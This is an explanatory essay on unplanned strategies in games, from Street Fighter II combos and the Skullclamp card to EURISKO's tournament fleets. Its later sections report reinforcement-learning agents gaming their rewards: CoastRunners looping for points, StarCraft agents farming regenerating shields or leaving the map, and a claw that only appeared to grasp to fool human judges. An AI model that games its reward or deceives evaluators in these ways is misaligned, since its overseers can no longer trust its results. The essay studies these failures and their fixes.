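# Unplanned strategies in multi-agent games and the limits of designer foresight

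## Games, designers and what counts as an unplanned strategy

An unplanned strategy is a way of playing a game that works well but that the game's designers did not intend or expect. Such strategies turn up in board games, video games and the simulated worlds where researchers train artificial intelligence (AI) systems. One of the best known is the combo in *Street Fighter II*, a fighting game that the Japanese company Capcom released to arcades in 1991. A combo is a chain of attacks so close together that the opponent has no time to recover between them.

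The special moves in the first *Street Fighter* required such exact timing that Infil, a writer on fighting games, calls them "virtually impossible to execute", and Capcom set out to loosen the controls in the sequel. Akira Nishitani, the lead designer, later said that once the program accepted slightly mistimed button presses, the team found that a player could launch a special move straight after landing an ordinary punch or kick (Rose, 2013, *Street Fighter II designer opens up about the cancelling 'bug'*). Nobody had anticipated this, but the team thought it was interesting, saw that it did no harm and left it in. *Street Fighter II* became the highest-grossing arcade game of 1991 in both the United States and Japan (Shea, 2022, *Returning To Round One*), and combos became a staple of the genre.

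Shea cites a second version of the story from a 2002 interview, in which the producer Noritaka Funamizu said he came across combos himself, as a glitch, while testing the game. Nishitani would not call them a bug, since the team chose to keep them. Funamizu and Nishitani were speaking eleven and twenty-two years after the release, respectively, so the details deserve some caution, but both agree that combos were in the game before anyone had planned them.

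### Players, strategies and rewards

In *Playing*, the game scholar Jesper Juul (2016) defines games as "rule-bound and mostly goal-oriented activities" whose main consequences are open to negotiation. AI researchers use the word more loosely, for any setting with rules, one or more players, and outcomes that are better or worse for each of them. A simulator in which a program learns to steer a car is a game in this sense. The player is whoever or whatever chooses the moves, and a program that does so is usually called an agent. The designer is whoever writes the rules, the score or the program, whether that is one person or a studio of several hundred.

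A strategy is a rule that says what a player does in each situation. "Block when the opponent jumps, throw when the opponent blocks, otherwise walk forward" would be a complete strategy for a very simple fighting game. Few human players could write out their own strategies. Machine learning researchers call a strategy a "policy", and there the rule is a computation that takes in the agent's observations and chooses an action.

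Many such agents learn by reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error to increase a numerical reward. The agent starts out acting more or less at random and receives rewards, perhaps +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The training algorithm then adjusts the policy so that actions which tended to precede high rewards become more likely, and this cycle often repeats millions of times. The aim is to find the policy with the highest expected total reward over a game. The designer decides what earns reward but doesn't tell the agent how to earn it.

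In games with opponents, self-play trains an agent against copies or earlier versions of itself. The opponents improve along with the agent, so the designer does not have to supply them or even know what good opponents would look like.

### Intended play, written rules, running program

People commonly use "the game" to mean any of three things: the play that the designer intends, which exists in design documents and in people's heads; the written rules and scoring; and the program as it runs, including any errors. Most of the surprises come from differences between these three.

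*Deus Ex*, an infiltration game released by Ion Storm in 2000, shows how a game's written rules can allow play that its designers did not intend. In a 2001 talk, *The Future of Game Design*, lead designer Harvey Smith described how players learned to climb walls with explosives. They stuck a proximity mine to a wall, hopped onto it, stuck a second mine higher up and hopped onto that, then reached back for the first mine and placed it higher still. They could scale any wall in the game this way and leave the area that the designers had laid out for them. The designers had deliberately made mines solid and able to stick to walls, and had let players stand on solid things and pick their mines up again. The program carried out each of these rules correctly, but together they let players climb walls that were meant to be barriers.

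In other cases the rules are sound, but the program doesn't follow them. A character might fall through a floor because two surfaces do not quite meet, and a designer would never find that fault by reading the rules. Nishitani's refusal to say "bug" implies that combos came from the rules rather than from a fault in the program. His team wrote the lenient timing rule on purpose, and it worked.

A player interacts directly only with the running program. Human players usually also have some idea of the intended play, from the manual, from similar games or from recognizing familiar objects such as walls. A reinforcement-learning agent has only its observations and its reward, unless the designer adds something else. When such an agent scores well in a way that defeats the purpose of the score, researchers call this specification gaming or reward hacking.

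### Emergent strategies, exploits and glitches

A strategy is emergent when it arises from the interaction of parts or players without being written into any of them. Smith illustrated the idea with a streetlamp that a sensor switches on at dusk. The light attracts crickets, their bodies eventually cover the sensor, and the lamp then stays on day and night, even though no component contains an instruction to keep it on.

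Smith considered mine climbing emergent too, though undesirable. Juul (2002), in *The Open and the Closed*, disagreed, because anyone who knows the rules about mines can work out the trick in a few steps. He classified it as simple "rule interaction", along with rocket jumping in *Quake III*, where a player fires a rocket at the ground and rides the blast. He reserved "emergent" for what people cannot easily deduce from the rules, such as the teamwork needed to play the shooter *Counter-Strike* well. Juul also rejected the designer's surprise as a test of emergence, because a critic would have to find out what Smith and his colleagues had understood at the time, and such biographical details reveal little about the game.

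The disagreement is partly over two meanings of "emergent". In *The Open, the Closed and the Emergent*, Soler-Adillon separates self-organisation, in which many local interactions produce a pattern that no participant aims at, from the appearance of something new. For the second meaning he draws on the theorist Peter Cariani, who asks the observer to first write down a model of the system and make predictions from it. Behaviour that departs from those predictions is emergent relative to that model. This answers much of Juul's complaint, since surprise is a respectable criterion once it is clear whose model is being used. It also shows why "emergent", which describes how a strategy comes about, should be kept separate from "unplanned", which means that the designer did not expect it. Mine climbing was certainly unplanned, whether or not it was emergent.

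An exploit is an unplanned strategy that gains an advantage the designer would not have allowed, but this definition can be hard to apply. In *Super Smash Bros. Melee*, a 2001 Nintendo fighting game, a character who dodges diagonally into the ground keeps its momentum and slides along the floor, and can attack while sliding. Players named this the wavedash. Many thought it was a glitch that Nintendo should remove, Inverse (2021) reports, but the game's director, Masahiro Sakurai, confirmed in 2008 that he had known about it before release and decided to leave it in. Competitive players regard it as a skill that takes years to master, which puts newcomers at a disadvantage. Nintendo removed the wavedash from the sequel, which dismayed nearly everyone who played seriously, according to Infil. If Sakurai remembered correctly, the wavedash was never strictly an exploit in *Melee*, because the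 designer allowed it, but by the sequel the studio was no longer willing to allow the same technique.

A glitch is behaviour of the running program that departs from the rules the designer meant to implement. Players do not always want glitches removed. In *Street Fighter III: 3rd Strike*, a defender blocks a projectile by holding the joystick away from the direction in which the attacker threw it. Infil's *Some Bugs Are Powerful But Situational* discusses a bug arising from this rule that lets certain characters, especially Urien, set up attacks that the opponent cannot block. Players knew it was a bug but kept it by staying with the older version of the game, and landing it became part of what a strong Urien player could do.

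### Unexpected is not the same as unwanted

Mine climbing was unexpected and unwanted, and Smith said his team might have capped the height had they known. Even so, he was pleased with what it showed about the game's flexibility. He had no reservations about another strategy that players found in *Deus Ex*. It "had never occurred to us", he said, and "We were delighted." One type of enemy soldier exploded when he died, which the designers meant as a reason to switch to a long-range weapon. Players lured the soldier to a locked safe before killing him, so that the blast opened the safe and saved them lockpicks. This worked because Smith's team had given the soldier a generic explosion that damaged whatever was nearby, whereas an older style of programming would have tied the explosion to the player alone.

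A strategy is unexpected if the designer did not foresee it, and unwanted if it harms the game or the people playing it. It can be one without the other. A combo was unexpected but welcome, and a designer who removed every unplanned strategy on sight would have removed it. A designer may also expect a nuisance, decide that preventing it would take too much work, and release the game anyway. The number of unexpected strategies is therefore a poor measure of how much harm they do.

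### Three ways of failing to foresee

Designers sometimes foresee a kind of behaviour but not the specific form it takes. Smith knew that flexible rules make exploits likely and that "bulletproofing" against them takes time and effort, but he described mine climbing as an exploit that his team at Ion Storm had failed to catch.

Designers sometimes notice a strategy and dismiss it. By his own account, Funamizu saw during a bug check that a second hit could follow the first, recorded the sequence on tape, and concluded that the timing was too difficult for the effect to be useful in a game. The team left it in as a hidden feature. They thought that perfect timing might yield four hits in a row, and later managed eight. Funamizu had underestimated how much people would practice something difficult.

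Sometimes the possibility never comes to mind, as with the soldier and the safe. Economists and decision theorists call this an unforeseen contingency, meaning an event missing from the designer's list of possibilities rather than one listed with a low probability. A designer who has put the chance of some trick at one in ten thousand can raise that estimate when evidence comes in, and can consider the consequences of being wrong. An unlisted event has no estimate to raise, and weighing the listed events carefully won't reveal it. The designer learns of it only if someone else thinks of it or it happens.

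Outsiders can rarely tell which of these failures occurred. The evidence is nearly always the designer's own recollection, and a designer has some reason to remember having known about the strategy. Sakurai made his statement about the wavedash seven years after the game was released. Juul was right that such biography is a poor basis for analysing a game, but we can't study what designers can foresee without it.

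### Designers who want to be surprised

Some designers seek emergence. Juul distinguishes games of emergence, where a few simple rules combine to allow many possible sessions, from games of progression, where the player meets a fixed series of challenges and has to perform the actions the designer planned. Chess and nearly all older games are games of emergence, while adventure games are the typical games of progression. Juul's rule of thumb is that people write walkthroughs for games of progression, listing every step to the end, and strategy guides for games of emergence, which have no fixed list of steps. Many games mix the two. Soler-Adillon objects to the label "games of emergence" because a game can allow many possibilities without anything emergent happening in it, and would rather call such games open.

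Even an open game can have predictable outcomes. Juul points out that someone always goes bankrupt in *Monopoly*, although no rule specifies this. *Counter-Strike* matches almost always lead to a fight because both teams want to win and fighting is the best way to do it. A designer may be able to foresee such outcomes without foreseeing how players will reach them.

*Deus Ex* is an immersive simulation, a genre that sets out to exploit this freedom by modelling its world in detail and letting players experiment instead of choosing among prepared solutions. Smith gave an economic reason for building games this way as well as an artistic one. If a card in a collectible card game listed its effect on every other card, the designer would have to think about each pair, and the card would be useless with cards that did not exist yet. A card that refers only to general classes of cards works with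 all of them. This saves the designer from considering every combination, but it also means that players will find exploits the designer did not foresee. Smith thought the trade-off was worthwhile. Players "felt completely robbed" when his team had scripted events by hand, as with one alarm that every player was bound to set off, however much they had invested in disabling security systems.

At the end of his talk, Smith guessed that designers might one day only set the parameters and leave the details to the players and to "the game's intelligent agents". Researchers who train agents by self-play already work much like this. They build a simulated world and a scoring rule, then let the agents learn how to play. In one well-known hide-and-seek experiment, the agents found moves that the researchers hadn't known were possible in the world they had built.

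## How rules that are simple alone combine into strategies nobody wrote

Agents in a simulated world and people in an arcade find unplanned moves in much the same way, by trying combinations of rules that the designer has checked only separately or in the pairings that came to mind. The designer of a card game, for instance, can judge whether each card is too strong by itself and test it with the few cards that obviously go with it, but testing it with all the others is far more work.

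A set of 300 cards contains 44,850 pairs and 4,455,100 groups of three. A tester who spent one minute on each pair would finish in about 750 hours, less than half a working year. At the same pace, the groups of three would take about 74,000 hours, or 37 working years, and the groups of four would take more than 2,700 working years.

Most of these combinations do nothing interesting, and an experienced designer knows which ones to skip. A card that rewards its owner when a creature dies needs checking mainly against cards that kill creatures. But the designer decides what to skip based on their own idea of which rules affect each other, and the surprises come when that idea is wrong. A late change to one card out of 300 means that 299 pairs and 44,551 groups of three may need checking again, because what testers learned about the old version may not hold for the new one.

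### Testers' hours and players' hours

Suppose a studio employs 50 testers for 2,000 hours each before releasing a game, for a total of 100,000 hours of testing. If a million people then start playing at once, they will play ten times that much in their first hour.

Suppose also that a person has a one-in-a-million chance of stumbling on a particular trick in any given hour. The testers would have had roughly a 10% chance of finding it before release. Together, the players would have a 63% chance of finding it in the first hour and would almost certainly find it within ten. If the game contained fifty such independent tricks, about 45 would still be undiscovered on release day.

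These figures somewhat overstate the players' advantage. Testers know the rules better than newcomers and deliberately look for problems, while most people spend their first hour learning the controls. Even so, if only one player-hour in a hundred went into trying something new, the players would catch up with the testers after ten hours. Only one player has to find a strategy, because that player can tell everyone else.

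Some players look for strategies without playing the game. In what they call theorycraft, they work out the strongest way to play from the rules and numbers, using arithmetic, spreadsheets or simulations, and then argue about the results in public. Theorycraft takes no luck and very little time when the important interaction is visible in the text of the rules, as it was with one notorious card.

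### Skullclamp

*Magic: The Gathering* is a card game in which players spend a resource called mana to put creatures and other cards into play. Its rules can encode any computation, but only a few are needed to understand the case of Skullclamp. Each creature has a power, which is the damage it deals, and a toughness, which is the damage needed to kill it. A creature also dies if its toughness falls to zero. Equipment cards, which were new at the time, attach to a creature and change its power or toughness. Their owner can later spend mana to move them to another creature.

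Skullclamp appeared in the *Darksteel* set on 6 February 2004. According to the printed text in mtg.wtf's *Skullclamp*, the card takes one mana to play and one to attach to a creature. It adds one to the creature's power, subtracts one from its toughness, and lets the card's owner draw two cards when the creature dies.

According to MTGGoldfish's *Evolution of Magic*, the card originally cost three mana to play and two to attach, and it only drew two cards when the equipped creature died. The developers judged this far too weak. They added one power and two toughness, tried a version in which the owner sacrificed the creature to draw the cards, and then went back to drawing them whenever it died. That version stayed in the file, unplayed, until a late meeting about Equipment.

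Both costs fell between that version and the printed card, but the change in toughness from +2 to −1 also changed what the card was for. With +2, the creature became harder to kill and its owner had to wait for the reward. With −1, attaching Skullclamp to a creature of toughness one killed it immediately, so the penalty became the quickest way to collect the two cards. A player writing in Star City Games' *Mixed kNuts* calculated that one Skullclamp and X + 1 mana turn X creatures of toughness one into 2X cards, so five mana and four small creatures yield eight cards. Decks that could sacrifice their own creatures did not need small ones.

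Wizards of the Coast, the game's publisher, banned Skullclamp in June 2004 (MTG Wiki, *2004*), four months after its release. That month Aaron Forsythe, who worked on the game at Wizards, published an explanation titled "Skullclamp, We Hardly Knew Ye". Card Kingdom's *On This Date in Magic History* quotes him asking how "such a ridiculous card" had made it through development. One reader had assumed that the developers made the card dangerously strong on purpose, to find the limit. After reading Forsythe's explanation, he wrote "Not one of them considered it a problem" in a newsgroup post archived as *Banning Skullclamp part two*.

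On that reader's account, the developers missed the problem rather than misjudging its risk. It is hard to blame complexity, since the problem involves only one card and the rule that creatures with no toughness die. The lateness of the change seems a better explanation, because the developers had formed their beliefs about Skullclamp when it still kept creatures alive. A card's strength also depends on what else is in the game. Skullclamp remains legal in Vintage, which admits nearly every card ever printed, but not in several narrower formats.

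### Combos and rocket jumps

The combos in *Street Fighter II* also came from simple rules. Akira Nishitani explained in remarks published by Game Developer that the more forgiving controls let a special move come out even if the player had pressed the button too early. An ordinary punch could already have landed by then, and a fighter who has just been punched cannot defend for a moment. The two rules, each harmless alone, therefore combined to guarantee a second hit.

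Uproxx's *Combos Were Originally A Bug And Other Hadoken-Worthy Facts* gives a different account, in which Nishitani was horrified and combos, one of the genre's basic techniques, survived only because the team had no time left to remove them. Nishitani's own statement that the team chose to keep them deserves more weight.

Rocket jumping, or riding the blast of a rocket fired at the floor, became famous in the 1996 shooter *Quake*, where it lifted players higher but took some of their health. John Romero led the game's design at id Software. Craddock writes in *25 Things You (Probably) Didn't Know About Quake* that Romero had spent dozens if not hundreds of hours building the game's levels and fighting his colleagues in them. But Romero learned of rocket jumping from a recording players sent him, and was delighted.

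The studio already knew something of the idea, however. Speed Demos Archive's *From whence came that rocket?* points out that a level in the studio's earlier game *Doom* has a well that the player is meant to reach by firing a rocket into a nearby wall and riding the thrust sideways. GamesRadar's *The secret game modes YOU invented* finds explosive jumps in *Rise of the Triad* as well, and suggests that id may have known the trick was possible in *Quake* without expecting what players would do with it. Unlike *Doom*, *Quake* let players aim at the floor. A designer could know that rockets push people, let players look down, and still not foresee the rocket jump. Experienced players worked it out, and the technique came to dominate online matches so thoroughly that beginners could hardly compete.

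Players of *Quake III Arena* found a similar but subtler technique called strafe jumping. Because of how the program calculates friction and velocity, a player who jumps repeatedly in certain patterns can exceed the normal speed limit. Tampere University's *What is strafe jumping?* summarises a study by Dylan Lederle-Ensign and Noah Wardrip-Fruin, who trace how the technique went from bug to feature. Players enjoyed the speed so much that they built new levels for it, and a modified game called *DeFrag*. A designer might guess at rocket jumping from a plain description of the rules, but would probably have to work through the arithmetic of movement to predict strafe jumping.

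### A program enters a fleet tournament

EURISKO, an early experiment in machine discovery, carried out a search of this kind through a rulebook that people were using at the same time. Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford University, built the program to discover useful concepts without much guidance. It worked from heuristics, or rules of thumb, and was supposed to produce new ones from its own results. Lenat's paper, *EURISKO* (1983), remains the main account of how the program won a wargame tournament twice.

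The game was *Trillion Credit Squadron*, part of the science-fiction game *Traveller*. Each player has a trillion credits to spend on a fleet of spaceships. More than a hundred pages of rules set out what armour, engines, weapons, fuel and crew cost and how each affects the others. Players design individual ships, then assemble them into a fleet that must meet further conditions, such as including enough ships that can refuel the rest. Lenat chose the game partly because the battles involve little tactical skill, so the better fleet usually wins and most of the strategy is in choosing the fleet.

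He estimated that designing a ship involved about 50 choices, with around ten options for each. That allows roughly 10⁵⁰ designs for one ship, before the rules exclude any, and a fleet could contain up to 100 different ships. The game's designers had tried to find the best fleet by building a detailed model using linear programming, a method for finding the best mix of ingredients when costs and benefits rise in proportion to quantity. They concluded from it that a fleet of about 20 enormous ships was optimal, and most entrants in the tournament came to a similar conclusion.

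EURISKO started from roughly the same place. Lenat entered 146 concepts by hand to describe the game, and a respectable fleet of 20 large ships, each with one huge gun. The program then changed the number, size and equipment of the ships, discarded illegal fleets, and simulated battles between the rest. After a battle it compared the two fleets and proposed several general rules, any of which would have favoured the winner. It checked these rules against earlier battles. If more than one rule survived, it built new fleets that obeyed one and broke the others, and simulated battles between those too. When fleet A beat B, B beat C and C beat A, it kept the competing rules at a lower rating and tried something very different.

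The early changes were random, but the fleets soon tended toward more and smaller ships with heavier armour. Each simulated battle took between 2 and 30 minutes. George Johnson, reporting for the Alicia Patterson Foundation in *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of Its Own*, put the total at about 10,000 battles over several weeks. Lenat let the program run overnight and reviewed its output each morning, deleting heuristics he thought were wrong and rewarding those he understood and liked. *Beyond Fixed Representations* (2026) reports that some of EURISKO's heuristics gained their ratings by exploiting the criterion used to score them, which helps explain why the program needed supervision.

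### The 1981 fleet

The resulting fleet had 96 ships of a permitted 100. Seventy-five were one type, slow and heavily armoured, with many small missile weapons instead of a big gun. At the price collins355 gives in *The infamous Eurisko fleet from 1981*, those 75 alone would use about 98% of the budget. One general rule EURISKO derived from its simulations was that the right choice in this game is usually nearly, but not quite, extreme. The ships' agility, for instance, was slightly above the minimum.

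In a typical battle, as Lenat describes it, about 15 of the opponent's 20 giants each sank one of EURISKO's 96 ships in the first exchange, while EURISKO's ships sank about five giants. That left 81 ships against 15. A second exchange left 70 against 11, two more left 46 against one, and a fifth ended the battle. A single shot from the opponent's guns could destroy even a giant, but against EURISKO's fleet it sank only one small ship out of nearly a hundred.

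Some finer details of EURISKO's ships exploited particular rules. A hit on the crew reduced it to the next lower power of ten, say from 370 to 100, or from 82 to 10. EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first hit left 100 aboard, still enough to run the ship. Most ships also carried a single laser, useless in combat, to absorb damage under an unrealistic rule about how hits were distributed. The designers' model missed advantages like the extra crew, perhaps because it was linear and these advantages depend on crossing a threshold rather than on buying more of something. This is a guess, since Lenat does not say what the model included.

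EURISKO found its strangest ship by accident. In one simulation, a losing side had only a tiny, unarmoured and very agile lifeboat left, and round after round the enemy could not hit it. EURISKO made such a ship a standard part of the fleet, then looked for something that could destroy it in case an opponent had the same idea. It chose a slow, unarmoured hulk with a large guidance computer and one accelerator weapon that was very easy to aim but useless against armour. The hulk would not have lasted long against an ordinary warship.

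A companion paper, Lenat's *Theory Formation by Heuristic Search* (1983), describes a heuristic that was especially good at finding odd combinations: if an operation takes two things of the same kind, try using the same thing for both. In arithmetic, this turns addition into doubling and multiplication into squaring. Fleets normally have carriers to bring fighters to the battle, and applying the heuristic to them produces a fighter that carries itself. Such a fighter needed only a little launching equipment, which it could discard once under way. Every fleet also had to hold back some tonnage as fuel tenders, and the same heuristic led to using warships for this. Damaged ships at the front could then change places with the tenders. The rules had always allowed that exchange, but players had used it only when they had little except tenders left.

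The tournament was a six-round knockout held over the 4 July weekend of 1981 at the Origins games convention in San Mateo, California. Lenat says nobody connected with the program had ever played the game or seen it played. His second opponent did some calculations and resigned before a shot was fired, and the later ones gave up in the first or second round of combat. His opponent in the final had also chosen heavy armour and few large guns. Lenat pointed out that if EURISKO's side were losing, it could put the unhittable ship in front, withdraw and repair the others, and start again, as often as necessary. The opponent did some calculations and surrendered.

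A similar though less extreme fleet took second place, so at least one person had arrived at this kind of design without a program. Retellings tend to leave this out. Lenat thought EURISKO's lack of common sense gave it an advantage, because people designed the kind of fleet that would work at sea, while the program had few preconceptions. He was surely partly right, given how many entrants brought 20 giant ships.

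### New rules and new loopholes

The organisers were dismayed that such a bizarre fleet had won, and rewrote the tournament rules. They banned the repair of damaged ships, which made the unhittable ship nearly worthless. They also slowed the exchange between front-line ships and tenders, and outlawed the self-carrying fighter. Lenat thought these changes created more loopholes than they closed.

EURISKO's 1982 fleet was almost the reverse of its 1981 fleet. Most of its ships were very fast and had no armour. Through one loophole, a damaged ship fired on itself and sank so that it would not reduce the agility of the whole fleet. Many of the detailed design rules from 1981 were useless, but the preference for nearly extreme solutions still worked and quickly led to a ship with massive weapons and practically no defence. In the final, that ship's presence alone made the opponent resign without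 firing. Experienced players had jeered at EURISKO's fleets in both years. The organisers planned further changes for 1983, including a ban on fuel tanks that ships could jettison, but EURISKO retired "semi-voluntarily", as White_Flame puts it in *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO*.

Each change closed a hole that the organisers could see but also changed how the rules around it interacted, much as editing one card means rechecking every pair that contains it. The organisers also had a year between tournaments and knew exactly who would be searching the new rules.

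### Whose victory it was

Lenat wrote that EURISKO's first win, in the 1981 tournament, made it the ranking player in the United States. In Hobby Pages' *Note to Self* (2025), a hobbyist trying to get the basic facts of that tournament straight found that they were becoming less clear and that the story was turning into legend.

Lenat gave himself 60% of the credit and EURISKO 40%, and said that neither could have won alone. He credited the program with all the innovative designs, and with recognising the significance of most of them. This is not quite consistent with his companion paper, where he says that EURISKO came upon the self-carrying fighter more or less by accident and did not appreciate its importance, and that the heuristic about using one thing twice "caused us to consider" warships as tenders. A commenter in the online discussion *Replicating Douglas Lenat's Traveller TCS win*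 argues that even 40% is probably too much, since Lenat was promoting his software. In the commenter's view, Lenat won the tournament and EURISKO was a tool that spared him tedious calculation.

Lenat was new to the game and won two years running, which suggests that his machine was doing something valuable but doesn't show what. A tournament battle usually took two to four hours, so fighting 10,000 by hand would have taken at least 20,000 hours. A newcomer with a fast simulator and a willingness to try absurd fleets might have done very well without any heuristics. Lenat could have tested this by switching off the heuristics, leaving the simulator and the random changes running, and comparing the fleets. *Beyond Fixed Representations* recommends relying on tests of this sort, called ablations, rather than on an observer's impression that something new has emerged. Lenat's papers report no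 such comparison for the fleets.

EURISKO's predecessor, the mathematics program AM, had seemed remarkably inventive until Lenat concluded that much of its success came from the programming language, Lisp, in which small random changes to a piece of code often produced a meaningful mathematical idea. He said that EURISKO used no new techniques for drawing lessons from battles, and that its apparent power came from the well-chosen way he had written down design rules.

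For decades no outsider could check, because Lenat kept the source code to himself and later said he had no copy. After his death, White_Flame and a fellow enthusiast found AM, EURISKO and files relating to *Traveller* in a public archive of Stanford's old computer system, where they had been password-protected during his lifetime. The program now runs again, and *EURISKO*, by seveno4, gives instructions for starting it in a revived version of its original programming environment, apparently with almost no changes to the code.

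Running the program is not the same as reproducing the victory, and White_Flame does not claim that anyone has reproduced it. Lenat did the fleet work on Xerox machines, so the files from his Stanford account may not match the version he used. His morning interventions are a greater obstacle, because someone would have to decide again which heuristics to delete and which to reward. The fleet would be easier to test than the program, because its design survives and anyone with the 1981 rules could simulate it against 20 giants. A good result would support Lenat's account of why the fleet won, but not his account of who thought of it.

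Critics also object that EURISKO found a flaw in a rulebook and learned nothing about war. Lenat agreed. He called its discoveries "synergistic loopholes" and doubted that many of them applied to real ships, since no navy protects itself by adding two sailors to a crew of 99. He wanted to win the tournament, and he expected any hundred-page model of the world to have flaws that would help him. The objection counts against EURISKO as a naval strategist, but such a program, in effect an early automated playtester, would be useful to a designer who wants to know what a rulebook permits. Lenat saw the same limit in every program that learns from a simulator. A program experimenting in a Newtonian simulation could rediscover Newton's mechanics, perhaps in a more elegant form, but it would never arrive at relativity, because the simulation would contain no relativistic effects.

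## Where the score and the program differ from the game the designer had in mind

EURISKO won its tournaments under rules its opponents could also read, and the organisers objected only to the results of those rules. Designers of training environments often have a different problem, which is that the agent plays a game they didn't mean to build. The score may reward something other than what they want, or the program may allow something they thought it ruled out.

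### Scores that pay for the wrong thing

*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) counts the training environment as part of the specification, so its definition of specification gaming includes exploiting faults in the program as well as in the score. One of its examples is a robot arm that had to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. The designers rewarded the agent for the height of the red block's bottom face while the arm was not touching the block. Picking up a block and placing it on another is difficult, so the agent flipped the red block over, which put its bottom face on top. To rule this out, the designers would have had to add two conditions that seem too obvious to write down until someone has seen the flipped block, namely that the red block's top face must be above its bottom face and that its bottom face must line up with the top of the blue block.

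The general problem is known as Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Suppose a thousand people play a boat-racing game, and those who finish sooner also score higher. A designer could reasonably conclude that the score measures racing skill. But faster finishes and higher scores go together because all thousand people are trying to race, and you can't tell from their results how a player who isn't trying to race would score. Training searches for whatever behaviour has the highest score, including behaviour that none of the thousand tried.

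### CoastRunners

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The game gives points for hitting targets along the route and none for progress around the course. The company's researchers assumed that the score would reflect finishing the race, and included the game in an internal benchmark for racing. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each lap so that they had just reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, but still scored 20% more than human players on average.

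Suppose circling earns the agent 30 points a second and finishing the race earns 5,000 in all. Circling overtakes racing after about 167 seconds. In a two-minute episode, the agent scores more by racing. In a five-minute episode, circling earns 9,000 points and racing still earns 5,000. The designer may have chosen the episode length for an unrelated reason, such as limiting computing time, and in doing so decided whether the agent would race.

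A bonus for finishing, say 10,000 points, would still leave the agent a reason to circle first. In the five-minute episode, finishing straight away would earn 15,000 points, more than the 9,000 for circling to the end. But if the course takes one minute, the agent can circle for four minutes, collect 7,200 points, and then finish for another 15,000. A larger bonus does not help, because the agent collects it either way. The designer would have to make the bonus shrink by more than 30 points a second or stop awarding points for the loop.

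One way to keep an agent from gaining points by going in circles is to reward changes in position instead of events. The designer gives each state of the game a number, called its potential, such as the boat's distance along the course in metres. The agent's reward is the change in potential. Moving forward 100 metres earns 100 points, drifting back the same distance loses 100, and a circle that ends where it began earns nothing. The general formula for the reward for moving from state *s* to state *s′* is γΦ(*s′*) − Φ(*s*), where Φ is the potential and γ is the factor by which the agent discounts later rewards. If γ is 1, the intermediate potentials cancel and the total depends only on where the agent started and ended. Krakovna and colleagues point out that intermediate rewards without this form can change which policy is best. The target rewards in CoastRunners lacked it, since the boat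 gained points for reaching a target and lost none for going back. This design relied on the unwritten assumption that a boat would pass each target once.

OpenAI suggested research directions rather than a corrected score. An agent could imitate human players, nearly all of whom try to finish, or people could judge its attempts during training. The company tried the second idea on a simulated claw meant to grasp objects. The judges knew what a grasp was but saw the claw from only one angle, and the agent learned to hold it between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be grasping. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of such cases, reports that the researchers then added visual cues to help the judges estimate depth.

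### Shields that grow back

A similar loop appeared in a game with several agents. In the benchmark introduced by *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (2019), each soldier in a small battle is a separate agent that acts only on what it observes nearby. The team fights units controlled by the game AI built into *StarCraft II*, a science-fiction war game. Beginners rarely win, so the designers also rewarded the team for dealing damage. *Retaining Suboptimal Actions to Follow Shifting Optima in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives one version of the formula: the health removed from enemies, plus 10 points for each enemy killed and 200 for winning the battle.

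Some enemies belong to a race called the Protoss, whose shields regenerate. Mikayel Samvelyan, one of the benchmark's creators, told Dharna and colleagues that his agents stopped killing these enemies even when they could. Instead, they repeatedly let the shields recover and shot them down again. If a shield is worth 50 points, stripping it five times earns 250, more than the 200 that the formula above gives for winning. The team can still collect the 200 if it wins before time runs out.

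The designers had assumed that damage was permanent. Subtracting reward for every point that regenerates would remove the gain from the cycle, just as a boat rewarded for distance along the course gains nothing by circling. Samvelyan's team patched the exploit, though Dharna and colleagues do not say how. Part of the problem may remain. *SMAClite* (2023), a paper on a lighter version of the benchmark, describes a reward scaled so that a team should earn at most 20 in a battle, then warns that the total can exceed 20 because health and shields regenerate.

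### Camping in NetHack

In NetHack, a dungeon game first released in 1987, the player must find an amulet at the bottom of a randomly generated dungeon and bring it back to the surface. An untrained agent will essentially never do this by chance, so it would learn nothing from a reward for success alone. Researchers usually train agents instead on the game's own score, which rises when the player kills monsters, collects gold or goes deeper.

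In a NetHack competition at the 2021 NeurIPS machine learning conference, many high-scoring agents "camped" on the early levels and killed whatever monsters appeared. The score had been a proxy for progress because a person who kills many monsters has usually gone down many levels to find them. But the scoring rules still counted kills when the player stayed put.

The same score can also produce the opposite fault. In *Motif*, Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023) trained an agent to maximise it. They found that the agent hurried down the dungeon for the gold and the points for new levels, and met monsters it was too weak to fight. A second agent, which never received the score as a reward, ended up with more points.

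The second agent's reward came from a large language model, Llama 2. The researchers collected the short messages that NetHack displays when something happens, showed them to the model in pairs, and asked which was preferable. They fitted a reward to these judgments, so that messages the model preferred received higher rewards. Agents trained on this reward killed more monsters, gained more experience and lived longer, as a sensible human player would. To guard against loops like the one in CoastRunners, the researchers divided the reward for each message by a power of the number of times it had already appeared in that game, so that repeating the same event brought less and less reward.

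Rewarding novelty can also go wrong. Peter Whidden, who trained an agent to play *Pokémon Red*, told Dharna and colleagues that he began by rewarding it for every screen that differed enough from those already seen. The agent soon left the first room, then stopped at a spot in the starting town with rippling water, swaying flowers and people walking about. The animations kept producing new combinations, so it could earn rewards by standing there. Whidden had assumed that a new screen meant a new place. Raising the threshold for how different a screen had to be got the agent moving again.

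### Leaving the battlefield

In other cases the score measures the right thing, but the program contains a way to raise it that the designer did not know about. Jakob Foerster, who also worked on the benchmark, recalled an example from early experiments with the same StarCraft battles, in which the team of agents received no intermediate rewards for damage. The team's rewards rose steadily, and the researchers thought the agents were learning to fight. When they looked at the behaviour, they saw the agents running out of the area in which the training software controlled them. *StarCraft II*'s built-in AI then took over their units and fought the battle rather well.

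The researchers wanted the team to win, and it did. They had never specified that the agents themselves should stay in command throughout, because they did not know that command could pass to anyone else. They fixed the environment by changing what happened at the boundary, so that the built-in AI could no longer step in. Dharna and colleagues observe that if the designers had instead penalized the team for leaving, the case would count as a fault in the score, so the line between the two kinds of fault depends partly on where the designer chooses to fix it. The choice matters in practice because a team that nearly always wins by leaving might accept a penalty and keep doing it, whereas changing the boundary removes the option.

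Hide-and-seek agents, too, got around their designers' intentions by exploiting the physics of their simulator.

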